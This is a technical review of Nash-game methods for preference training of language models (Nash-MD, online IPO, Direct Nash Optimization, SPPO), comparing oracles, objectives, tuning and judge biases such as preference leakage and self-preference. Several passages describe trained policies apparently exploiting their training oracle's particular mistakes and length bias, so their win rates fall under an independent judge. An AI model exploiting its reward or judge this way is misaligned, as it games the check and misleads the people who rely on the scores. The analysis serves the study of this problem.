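Munos and colleagues trained preference models of three sizes, with 110 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, on 92,820 human judgements comparing pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy on held-out judgements rose with size, but only slightly from 3 to 11 billion, so they used the 3-billion-parameter model, T5X-XL, as the oracle. They compared it with a reward model only at that size. The preference model reached a peak accuracy of about 0.78 and the reward model about 0.76, a much smaller gap than the 8.3 points that Dong and colleagues later found between their two oracles on reasoning.

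If all the errors were random flips, these accuracies would mean flip rates of 22% and 24%. Lowering $\tau$ by about 7% would then compensate for the difference, according to the previous section's noise formula. But accuracy doesn't show whether the two models make the same mistakes, and a policy can exploit a mistake that only its own oracle makes. Calandriello and colleagues also say that the evaluation prompts in both papers came from XSum, a collection of news articles, so accuracy on Reddit summaries may not carry over.

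The policy was a smaller model, T5X-L, with 770 million parameters, which they first fine-tuned on good summaries. They tried four values of $\tau$ and chose 0.008 for every game method. A penalty this light has little effect on the equilibrium. If the starting model gave two responses equally often and one was preferred 60% of the time, the equilibrium policy would favor that one by about 270,000 to 1. They also tried nine values of $\beta$ and trained each policy for 10,000 steps. The length of training probably limited the policies more than the penalty did.

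### The same policies under two judges

Munos and colleagues asked PaLM 2 Large which of two summaries was better, with the same instruction they had used to initialize their preference model. The table gives each Nash-MD policy's win rate against the RLHF baseline, in percent. The 95% margins of error are at most 3.2 points for the training oracle and 2.3 for PaLM 2.

| Weight of the starting model ($\beta$) | Training oracle | PaLM 2 Large | Change |
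|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 74.1 | 48.9 | −25.2 |
| 0.125 | 76.9 | 59.8 | −17.1 |
| 0.25 | 75.2 | 51.9 | −23.3 |
| 0.375 | 74.4 | 56.1 | −18.3 |
| 0.5 | 66.1 | 50.1 | −16.0 |
| 0.625 | 45.0 | 43.6 | −1.4 |
| 0.75 | 34.0 | 28.4 | −5.6 |
| 1 (best response) | 16.7 | 14.8 | −1.9 |

For the five policies with $\beta$ of 0.5 or less, the average win rate against RLHF falls from 73% under the training oracle to 53% under PaLM 2. Munos and colleagues also tested four policies from a variant called Nash-EMA, in which the opponent's parameters are a running average of the policy's past parameters. All four beat RLHF under the training oracle, but only one does under PaLM 2, with a win rate of 51.0%. Across all twelve game-trained policies, the average drop is 15 points.

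Noise alone can't explain this pattern, since the three win rates that were already below 50% did not rise. The training oracle seems to overrate the policies trained with it, which would be expected if they had exploited its particular mistakes. PaLM 2 could also be biased towards the RLHF policy's style. The reward model would probably have favoured the RLHF policy in the same way if it had been the judge.

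The training-oracle figures must be plain win rates or very close to them, although Munos and colleagues label them as regularized preferences, which would also include the KL terms. The difference matters because those terms could lower the RLHF policy's score for a reason unrelated to the oracle. A policy can win almost every comparison with the starting model only by concentrating on responses that the starting model rarely gives, which raises its KL divergence from that model and so lowers its regularized payoff. At $\tau = 0.008$, the highest possible regularized payoff against the starting model is about $1 + \tau \log \tau = 0.961$, but the table gives 0.986 for the policy with $\beta = 0.125$.

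Most of the ranking stays the same when the judge changes. Including the RLHF baseline and the starting model, there are 14 policies and 91 pairs, and the winner changes in seven pairs. Four of the seven involve RLHF, which beats 4 of its 13 opponents under the training oracle and 8 under PaLM 2. The policy with $\beta = 0.125$ beats all the others under both judges, but chance probably raised its 59.8% score against RLHF slightly. The policies with the next two values of $\beta$ score 51.9% and 56.1%, and this unevenness suggests variation between training runs. The average of the three scores is 56%.

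The results also show almost no sign of cycles. Under the training oracle, the 14 policies can be ranked without any cycles. Under PaLM 2, a few cycles appear among four policies, but every win rate in them is within 1.2 points of 50%. Responses to a single prompt could still form cycles that disappear in the average over prompts.

### What the RLHF baseline changed

The RLHF baseline learned from the reward model, so the comparison changed both the oracle and the objective. The two oracles were the same size and were trained on the same data, which made them more similar than the oracles in many later comparisons, but they differed in type and somewhat in accuracy.

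Regularization strength also differed. Munos and colleagues chose a $\tau$ of 0.05 for RLHF from five values. For closely matched responses, the game's $\tau$ of 0.008 corresponds to about 0.032 in reward maximization, so the RLHF baseline's penalty was roughly 1.6 times as strong. The baseline was still strong, and scored 99.0% against the starting model under PaLM 2, the highest of any policy.

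The experiment lacks two of the four combinations in the earlier table. No policy learned the game from the reward model, and none maximized reward with the preference model. The closest to the second is the best-response policy ($\beta = 1$), which trained against an unchanging opponent, the starting model, so each response had a fixed score equal to its win rate against that model. The Nash-MD policy with $\beta = 0.125$ beats the best-response policy 84% of the time with PaLM 2 as the judge, which looks like a large effect of the objective.

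Munos and colleagues suggest that the best-response policy, whose only opponent was the starting model, may have overfitted to the preference model. Overfitting should have given it an unusually high score against that opponent under the training oracle, but it scored 93.3%, the lowest of all the trained policies, while self-play scored 98.1%. Slow learning is a more likely explanation. Once nearly every response beats the starting model, the payoffs barely differ, so the policy has little to learn from. An opponent that improves avoids this problem, as does a reward that keeps rising, and neither solution has anything to do with preference cycles.

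Munos and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept that Nash-MD could be implemented for a language model. They did not tune each method separately, and they say that ranking the methods would take larger experiments. Later summaries can omit these caveats. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports the 0.598 as a win rate over "the same model aligned via RLHF", without mentioning the difference between the oracles.

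### Later versions of the experiment

Calandriello and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, compared Nash-MD with four other methods, a comparison the first paper lacked. They trained all five on a preference model of the same size, built in the same way, and used PaLM 2 as the judge. One of the other four was online DPO, a form of iterative DPO that samples a new pair of responses for every update. They tuned each method separately and repeated the best setting with three random seeds.

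Nash-MD beat a reward-model RL baseline 72.9% of the time, and online DPO beat the same baseline 72.7% of the time. Nash-MD beat online DPO 48.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points across comparisons. So when DPO had access to the same preference model, it did as well as Nash-MD. But the preference model may not have caused the whole gain over RL, because the researchers selected checkpoints differently. They fixed the RL checkpoint in advance, after choosing its settings at 10,000 steps, and then chose the other methods' checkpoints from up to 30,000 steps by their win rates against the RL checkpoint.

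Another game method, identity preference optimization (IPO), did better. Its loss moves the gap between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, measured relative to the starting model, towards a fixed target. Calandriello and colleagues prove that its online form has the same expected update direction as self-play. Online IPO beat the RL baseline 79.1% of the time and beat online DPO 60.8% of the time, which is evidence that the objective matters when the oracle is held constant. On the log-odds scale, online DPO's lead over the RL baseline is about three quarters of IPO's.

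Online IPO also beat Nash-MD, with 62.1%. In the first paper, the best Nash-MD policy had beaten self-play with 59.2%. Both papers used the same type of oracle and the same family of judge, so something else must explain the reversal. Munos and colleagues suggest that tuning may be the cause. Calandriello and colleagues tried values of $\tau$ starting at 0.1, more than 12 times the earlier 0.008. If $\tau$ means the same thing in both papers, the larger penalty may have limited Nash-MD's performance.

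Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, reimplemented Nash-MD with an oracle built on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They treated this oracle as the ground truth, which lets them compare algorithms but assumes the oracle is perfect. They also found a sampling bug in the Nash-MD trainer in version 0.13.0 of TRL, a public training library, so results from that version may understate or overstate the method's performance.

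Some evidence suggests that the choice of oracle matters less for summarization. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) sampled up to 64 responses per prompt from an unmodified model and computed the Nash mixture over them. On the same Reddit dataset, this method gave similar win rates with PairRM and with an 8-billion-parameter preference model, as judged by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The test used only 100 prompts, so it could have missed a difference of several points. The method also only reweights the starting model's own responses, which leaves less room to exploit an oracle's mistakes than thousands of training steps do.

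## Direct Nash Optimization: GPT-4 as the oracle

The oracle in the first NLHF experiments had 3 billion parameters. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest language models available, as the oracle to train a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Their best model had a length-controlled win rate of 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which they reported as the highest for any model of its size. But GPT-4-Turbo also wrote some of the training responses and judged the benchmark, and they used the DPO loss, so we learn more from the experiment about training with GPT-4 than about the Nash game.

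### The derived objective and the practical one

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) starts from the game without a KL penalty. In each round, the reward of a response is its win rate against the current policy, $r_t(y) = P(y \succ \pi_t)$, and the target for the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{r_t(y)/\eta}.$$

This is mirror descent with the current policy as the opponent, except that a larger $\eta$ here means a smaller step. DNO reaches the target by solving a prediction problem. For two responses, it defines

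$$z = \sigma\big(r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2)\big), \qquad \hat z = \sigma\left(\eta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \eta \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\right)$$

and adjusts $\pi$ to minimize the cross-entropy $-z \log \hat z - (1-z)\log(1-\hat z)$, which is lowest when $\hat z = z$. For example, suppose $y_1$ beats the current policy 80% of the time and $y_2$ beats it 30% of the time. The gap is 0.5, so $z$ is 0.62. With $\eta = 0.25$, the loss is lowest when the odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ have risen by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4. If every round hits its target, the average of all the policies converges to the Nash policy.

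The practical version, which produced all the experimental results, sets $z$ to 1 for the winner of each pair. That turns the loss into the DPO loss, with the current policy as the reference model. A response that wins narrowly has the same target as one that wins easily, and the loss for a single pair keeps falling however far apart the two probabilities move.

Rosset and colleagues justify the change by rescaling. Multiplying the rewards and $\eta$ by the same constant leaves the target policy unchanged but moves $z$ towards 1. With a constant of 10, the $z$ in the example rises from 0.62 to 0.99. A large constant also weakens their bound on the learning error, so they train only on pairs with a large gap between winner and loser.

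"Direct Nash Optimization" acknowledges the method's resemblance to DPO and concludes that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the Nash equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues regard the practical version as an online form of DPO. Wu and colleagues point out that it uses the DPO loss instead of the loss derived in the paper. They also contrast its reliance on GPT-4 with their own method, which they say needs no strong external supervision.

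### How GPT-4-Turbo chose the training pairs

The starting model was Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral-7B that Rosset and colleagues had fine-tuned for one epoch on instruction data. They divided about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into three parts and used one part per round. For each prompt, the current policy generated five responses and GPT-4-Turbo generated a sixth. GPT-4-Turbo then scored all six together, giving each up to 6 points for qualities such as relevance, correctness and concision.

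Only a response with 5 or 6 points could be a winner. The loser had to score at least 2 points lower, or 1 point lower if the winner came from the policy. Each round also reused some pairs from earlier rounds to stop the policy from returning to old mistakes.

The oracle gives every response a number, so the six scores for a prompt cannot form a cycle. Training on these labels therefore never tested the game's main theoretical advantage over a reward. A response's score may still depend on the other responses to the same prompt, which isn't true of a scalar reward model. GPT-4-Turbo's answers averaged 4.99 points in the first round and 4.59 in the third, while the policy's average rose from 3.46 to 5.25. Rosset and colleagues don't know why GPT-4-Turbo's scores fell, but stronger competition or the different prompts in each round could be the reason.

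The scoring instructions penalized wordiness in several places, yet the policy's average response grew from 162 words to 671 after one round, then fell to 361 after two. Its average score rose by more than a point in the first round. Rosset and colleagues suspected that GPT-4-Turbo favoured length despite the instructions, rather than that the longer answers were much better, and they described the jump in length as wasted computation.

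### Judgements, text and new samples

In DNO, GPT-4-Turbo judged responses and wrote some of them, and the policy supplied new samples in every round. Rosset and colleagues ran several variants that remove or change one or more of these elements. Their reimplementation of SPIN, an earlier method, treats GPT-4-Turbo's answer as the winner and the policy's response as the loser without using a judgement. DNO-Restrictive uses GPT-4-Turbo's judgements but keeps only the pairs in which GPT-4-Turbo's own answer wins. DNO-Lookahead collects all the pairs from a full DNO run and trains the starting model on them in a single shuffled pass.

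| Training | GPT-4 text | GPT-4 judgements | New samples each round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 10.8 | 7.0 | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuning on winning answers | yes | no | no | 11.6 | 8.0 | 6.92 |
| SPIN | yes | no | yes | 16.2 | 16.1 | 7.55 |
| Offline DPO | some | yes | no | 19.5 | 18.2 | 7.38 |
| DNO-Lookahead | yes | yes | no | 18.6 | 18.3 | 7.70 |
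| DNO-Restrictive | yes | yes | yes | 21.6 | 19.2 | 7.46 |
| DNO | yes | yes | yes | 22.6 | 25.0 | 7.48 |

At these win rates, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2 points.

Training the policy to imitate GPT-4-Turbo's responses adds less than one point of length-controlled win rate. SPIN, which contrasts such responses with the policy's own, adds 5.4 points. DNO-Restrictive adds another 5.4 by using the oracle's judgements to discard SPIN's doubtful pairs. By the third round, it kept only 9,900 new pairs, where SPIN would have created about 100,000.

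The full method also lets the policy's own responses win. Rosset and colleagues consider this essential, and the full method's raw win rate is indeed 5.8 points higher than DNO-Restrictive's. With length control, the gain is only 1.0 point, well within the margin of error. DNO's responses on the benchmark were 24% longer, so most of the raw gain may come from the evaluator favoring long answers.

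DNO-Lookahead gives the clearest estimate of the effect of on-policy training, because it uses the pairs from DNO's three rounds and changes only how the model learns from them. Training in successive rounds raises the AlpacaEval score by 4.0 points with length control and 6.7 without. However, DNO-Lookahead has the highest MT-Bench score of all. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many questions.

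The table has no run in which GPT-4-Turbo judges only the policy's own responses, so we can't say how well DNO would have done with GPT-4-Turbo as a judge but not as a writer. In the main DNO run, both responses came from the policy in 47% of the 214,000 new pairs, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the winner in 27% and the loser in 26%. Rosset and colleagues also didn't train with a second oracle or with the derived loss. They compared versions of only one of the four models in the earlier table, iterative DPO with a strong oracle.

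The 33% result comes from a larger run with 600,000 prompts and six rounds. The paper's abstract reports a gain from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is a raw win rate and the 33% is length-controlled. With length control throughout, the model rose from 10.8% to 33.1%, a gain of 22 points instead of 26. Even with GPT-4 as the evaluator, the model improved little overall on MT-Bench, where answers to a different set of questions are graded individually. Its score went from 6.88 to 6.97 over the same six rounds, with a peak of 7.42 in the second.

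In the larger run, judgements from GPT-4-Turbo, then a frontier model, cost about $34,000 per round at 2024 prices, compared with about $6,000 for sampling the policy's responses.

### The comparison with self-rewarding models

Rosset and colleagues argue that a better annotator leads to a better policy. Their main evidence is a comparison with *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model judged its own responses and trained on the results with iterative DPO. DNO's 7-billion-parameter model had a raw win rate of 25.0% after three rounds on UltraFeedback, against 20.4% for the self-rewarding model. Rosset and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to the annotators and say the Llama annotator initially agreed with only 65% of human preferences.

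That 65% is for a baseline model that never labelled any training pairs. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on examples of good judgements, which raised its agreement with people to 78.7%, and this model labelled the first set of pairs. The model that labelled the second set reached 80.4%. Rosset and colleagues did not have a figure for GPT-4-Turbo on the same test, so we don't know how large the gap between the two oracles is.

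The two experiments also differed in most other respects. Yuan and colleagues used prompts from Open Assistant and new prompts that a language model wrote in the same style. Rosset and colleagues considered the comparison valid partly because they mistakenly believed both studies used UltraFeedback. Yuan and colleagues' model trained on about 11,000 preference pairs, a twentieth as many as DNO. It had two rounds of DPO, since the first "iteration" was ordinary fine-tuning, and it was never trained on GPT-4's text. The starting models differed in size and training, and only DNO used the benchmark's judge, GPT-4-Turbo, as its oracle.

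A smaller experiment by Rosset and colleagues holds the model and method constant. They ran offline DPO once on all 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs and once on only the 42,000 pairs with clear gaps in score. The raw win rate was 9.6% with all the pairs and 11.6% with the filtered ones. This is consistent with cleaner labels helping, but the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and both runs used the same oracle.

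Self-rewarding training makes the confound harder to remove because each round changes both the policy and the oracle. Between the second and third models of Yuan and colleagues, the raw win rate rose from 15.4% to 20.4%. Better labels and the additional round of training could each explain part of that rise. Using the first labeller in both rounds would separate these effects. Average response length also grew from 1,552 to 2,552 characters, which further complicates the comparison.

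The strength of an LLM judge also depends on its prompt. The baseline model agreed with 65.1% of human preferences when the prompt added up points for separate qualities, but with only 26.6% when the prompt described five levels of quality as multiple-choice options. Since guessing would give about 50%, many of the failures to agree were probably ties. Describing the oracle as GPT-4 is therefore incomplete without the prompt, and two experiments with the same judge may have oracles of different strength.

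*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version of self-rewarding training in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. If the new policy fits this reward exactly, each round squares the odds between two responses, so odds of 60 to 40 become 69 to 31. Training therefore shifts probability towards responses that were already more likely. This helps if those responses are usually good, but it adds no new information about what people prefer.

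### When the oracle is also the evaluator

GPT-4-Turbo chose DNO's training pairs, and a version of it also compares the answers on AlpacaEval. Any bias shared by the two, such as a preference for certain formatting, affects training and then raises the benchmark score, even if people don't share that preference. Changing the evaluator revealed much of this effect for the 3-billion-parameter oracle in the previous section, but AlpacaEval can't reveal it for DNO in the same way because its evaluator is a version of the oracle.

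GPT-4-Turbo's text creates a second link between training and evaluation. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on the judge's own output in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The three original models then judged these "student" models in pairwise comparisons.

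Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as the judge exceeds its average win rate across the two judges. This is then averaged over both students. For example, if each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. The table gives the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers.

| What the student learned from | Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
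|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers (fine-tuning) | same model | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| Teacher's answers (fine-tuning) | same series | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Teacher's answers (fine-tuning) | same family, different series | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Teacher's preferences (DPO) | same model | 7.7 | 2.7 |

Learning from a judge's preferences produces much less leakage than learning from its text. This is reassuring for experiments in which an LLM only compares the policy's responses, although Li and colleagues did not repeat the DPO step over several rounds the way game methods do. DNO combines the two cases, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the winning response in about a quarter of its new pairs.

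If DNO's length-controlled win rate of 22.6% contained as much leakage as the DPO case on AlpacaEval, an unrelated judge would give it about 21.4%. With as much leakage as the first row, the figure would be 15.6%, still above the starting model's 10.8%. These rough estimates assume that leakage works the same way when the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo itself rather than another student, which nobody has tested.

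The size of the effect also varies greatly between teacher pairs. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average score over both benchmarks was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen-2.5-14B students. Both pairs that included Gemini scored 16% to 28%. GPT-4o and Llama may simply judge responses similarly, in which case replacing one with the other as the evaluator would not expose a bias they share.

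Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues used another model to rewrite the responses in a neutral style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage does not require judges to recognize their own students' responses, since the judges could not do so reliably.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses, is a related problem. GPT-4-Turbo scored its own answers during DNO's training, so they could have won too many pairs. On AlpacaEval, the same tendency would favour the reference answers and lower the trained model's score, unless the model had learned to write like GPT-4.

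Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong judge's own answer may be the better one. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) therefore counts a judge's choice of its own summary as illegitimate only if other "gold" judges prefer the alternative. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) applies a similar correction and finds that the apparent bias of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model may be due to the quality of its responses, and that larger models show less self-preference than smaller ones.

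*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a different objection, that some of a judge's wrong votes for itself are ordinary errors, because a judge that can't solve a problem will make mistakes whoever wrote the answers. Comparing judges with proxies of similar ability reduced measured self-preference by 98.76% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, so ordinary errors can account for nearly all of the effect there. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

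Detailed scoring rules like DNO's don't necessarily remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how judges treat their own and other models' outputs, with a ratio above 1 indicating self-preference. For the outputs the judges found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 1.03 on HealthBench, which covers medical questions. Familiarity with the text therefore doesn't explain all of the bias in programming, although little bias remains in medicine once familiarity is accounted for.

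During DNO's training, GPT-4-Turbo came to score the policy's responses above its own, which suggests that its self-preference was not overwhelming. But using one model as both oracle and evaluator doesn't guarantee that its training scores and evaluation judgments will agree. After a further round of training, the policy won only a quarter of AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4-Turbo. The prompts and judging instructions differed between training and AlpacaEval, so the policy may have learned to satisfy the 6-point scoring rules more than GPT-4's general preferences.

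Rosset and colleagues also ran six tests that require no GPT-4 judge. The average score rose from 65.2% to 67.5% over the three rounds of DNO. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. Some of the improvement is therefore independent of GPT-4's preferences, but these tests are weak evidence of the quality of the open-ended chat responses that DNO trained the model to write. Yuan and colleagues did check their chat results with human raters, who compared responses to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them. The raters agreed with GPT-4 that each round brought an improvement, but they were the researchers themselves.

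## Self-Play Preference Optimization: several objectives trained on the same small ranker

Direct Nash Optimization used one of the strongest oracles of its time. A month later, Wu and colleagues published Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which uses PairRM, a ranker with 0.4 billion parameters. They also trained iterative DPO and IPO on PairRM's judgements, with the same starting model and prompts. These runs fill only the weak-oracle column of the earlier table, so they can't measure the effect of the oracle. Any difference between them must come from the objective, the tuning or chance. SPPO scored highest on AlpacaEval, but another group's iterative DPO model, also trained with PairRM, came much closer to it than Wu and colleagues' DPO did, so tuning may account for a good part of the gap.

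### How PairRM compares responses

PairRM uses DeBERTa-v3, an encoder model that reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate any. For each pair of responses it outputs a relative score $s(y, y')$, which the logistic function turns into a preference probability:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(y, y'; x)\big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. PairRM scores each pair separately, so its scores needn't add up this way and its preferences can form a cycle.

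Jiang and colleagues describe two ways to find the best of several candidates with such a model. One compares every pair and combines the scores. The other makes a single pass through the list, keeping the winner of each comparison, which takes four comparisons for five candidates. SPPO needs a win rate for every response, so it has to compare every pair. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, which is one reason to use a small oracle.

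Wu and colleagues say that PairRM was trained on human preference data and performs about as well as UltraRM-13B, a reward model more than 30 times its size, on Auto-J, a set of pairwise comparisons. They give no accuracy figures. Like RewardBench, Auto-J is limited because its pairs are fixed.

PairRM's probabilities can also be poorly calibrated. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the winning and losing responses were in meaning by comparing their embeddings, which are numerical representations produced by a separate language model. Even when similarity was above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, PairRM often strongly favored one response. SPPO is more exposed to this kind of overconfidence than DPO is.

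### From the multiplicative-weights update to the SPPO loss

SPPO starts from the same kind of update as Direct Nash Optimization, here with the normalizer written out:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}\big].$$

A larger $\eta$ here means a larger step. The normalizer $Z_t$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives the change that each response should undergo:

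$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t.$$

The difficulty is $\log Z_t$, which depends on every response the policy could give. Rosset and colleagues removed it by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another. Wu and colleagues instead replace it with the constant $\eta/2$ and fit each response separately by least squares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

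$\hat P$ is the response's average win rate against the five sampled responses, including itself. A response certain to beat the other four therefore has a $\hat P$ of 0.9. With $\eta = 1$, the loss is lowest when that response's probability has risen by a factor of $e^{0.4}$, or 1.49. A response certain to lose to the other four has a $\hat P$ of 0.1, and its probability should fall by the same factor. If a response wins half its comparisons, its probability should not change.

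SPPO differs from DPO and IPO in practice mainly because it gives the winner and the loser separate targets. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the difference $L_w - L_l$, where $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. This difference can grow even while the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's log-probability falls faster. Wu and colleagues consider this a weakness of pairwise losses, and SPPO avoids it by giving the winner its own target. This argument for SPPO does not depend on cycles or equilibria.

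Wu and colleagues justify the constant by assuming that each response beats any other with probability 1 or 0, and that the two cases are equally common. With many responses, every win rate then approaches one half and $\log Z_t$ approaches $\eta/2$. But if every response wins half the time, the policy has nothing to learn. They also justify the constant as an approximate baseline, which policy-gradient methods subtract from the reward to reduce random variation.

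More generally, $\eta/2$ is the lowest possible value of $\log Z_t$, because a policy's average win rate against itself is exactly one half and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. How far the true value lies above $\eta/2$ depends on $\eta$. Suppose half of a policy's responses are good, half are bad, and a good one always beats a bad one, so their win rates are 75% and 25%. With $\eta = 1$, $\log Z_t$ is 0.53, so approximating it as 0.50 introduces little error.

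In practice, $\eta$ is much larger. Chen and colleagues, who follow Wu and colleagues' setup closely, set it to 1,000. In the same example, this makes $\log Z_t$ about 749 and the constant 500. The exact update would double the probability of each good response and almost eliminate the bad ones. SPPO's target would multiply the probability of each good response by $e^{250}$, which is impossible because the good responses already have half of the total probability.

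Training can't come near such targets, so how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. As long as $\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ is small compared with the target, each step changes a response's log-probability roughly in proportion to $\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Wu and colleagues interpret the loss as a policy gradient with the win rate as the reward. The loss closely resembles self-play Nash-MD-PG with $\tau = 1/\eta$, which is 0.001 here. But SPPO measures distance from the policy at the start of the round instead of from the original model, and it learns from responses sampled at that point.

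We can therefore infer little about the trained models from the convergence proof. It shows that the average of $T$ policies approaches the Nash policy, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, if each round reaches its target exactly and $\eta$ is of the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$. The experiments ran for only three rounds, probably used a much larger $\eta$, and evaluated the latest policy instead of the average.

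### DPO, IPO and SPPO with the same oracle

The main experiment started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an instruction-tuned chat model, and ran for three rounds, each using a different third of the UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2.0 results in percent and average response lengths in characters.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
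| Starting model | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81 | 20.44 | 1,723 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23 | 24.46 | 2,028 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30 | 23.39 | 2,189 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78 | 20.77 | 1,693 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08 | 23.38 | 2,660 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06 | 22.47 | 2,760 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 23.51 | 1,855 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89 | 27.62 | 2,019 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 |

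After one round, all three objectives have raised the length-controlled score by about 7 points, and their scores are within 1.0 point of each other. Most of that gain must come from PairRM's labels and the policy's new responses, which all three share. Over the next two rounds, SPPO gains another 3.7 points, while DPO loses 1.5 and IPO loses 3.7.

SPPO finishes 6.2 points above DPO and 8.5 above IPO. The standard error of such a difference is about 2.2 points, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. SPPO's lead over DPO's best round is 4.3 points, but this comparison slightly favours DPO because that round is selected by its benchmark score.

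These gaps should not be attributed to an advantage of game objectives over non-game ones. All three methods choose their pairs by the average PairRM score against the other samples, and repeat this with new responses each round. Within a round, every response has one fixed average score or win rate, so a cycle in PairRM's preferences can affect training only through how those averages change between rounds. IPO can also be considered a game objective because of its link to self-play, and it beat DPO in the summarization experiments of Calandriello and colleagues, but it does worse than DPO here. SPPO and IPO, the two objectives most strongly connected to the Nash game, are therefore at opposite ends of the ranking, with DPO between them.

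In the fifth version of their preprint, Wu and colleagues give IPO's length-controlled win rate as 25.45% in the text, but the highest IPO value in their table is 23.78% and the final one is 20.06%. SPPO's lead over IPO is 3.1 points using the figure in the text and 8.5 points using the table's final value. In 2026, Chen and colleagues write that they implemented iterative DPO and IPO themselves, but their scores match those in Wu and colleagues' table to the second decimal. The scores are probably copied, so they don't independently confirm the original runs.

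Wu and colleagues also applied SPPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again with PairRM. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 38.8%, a larger gain than Mistral's. They published no DPO or IPO results for that model, so the gain could come from the objective, the oracle's labels or the starting model's ability to learn from them.

### Snorkel's DPO model and the tuning of the baseline

Snorkel AI had already trained the same Mistral model with three rounds of iterative DPO, using PairRM as the oracle. Wu and colleagues adopted its prompt split and its rule for choosing pairs. The two DPO models share a method, an oracle and a starting model, but their scores differ widely.

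| Final model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11 | 14.72 | 7.51 | 12.6 |
| DPO (Wu and colleagues) | 22.30 | 23.39 | 7.09 | – |
| DPO (Snorkel) | 26.39 | 30.22 | 7.58 | 20.7 |
| SPPO | 28.53 | 31.02 | 7.59 | 23.3 |

On AlpacaEval with length control, the two DPO models, Snorkel's and Wu and colleagues', differ by 4.1 points, while Snorkel's model and SPPO differ by 2.1, about one standard error. On MT-Bench, Wu and colleagues' DPO model is 0.42 points worse than the starting model, and Snorkel's is level with SPPO. SPPO's lead of 2.6 points on Arena-Hard is also about one standard error. Its clearest advantage over Snorkel's model is that it wins about as many raw comparisons with responses that are 21% shorter.

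If we treat Snorkel's model as a well-tuned DPO baseline, two thirds of SPPO's 6.2-point lead disappears. That may be too generous to DPO, since the two groups' training could have differed in more than hyperparameters, and developers are more likely to release a model that turned out well. Still, the two DPO models used the same oracle, and the gap between them is as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to a new objective.

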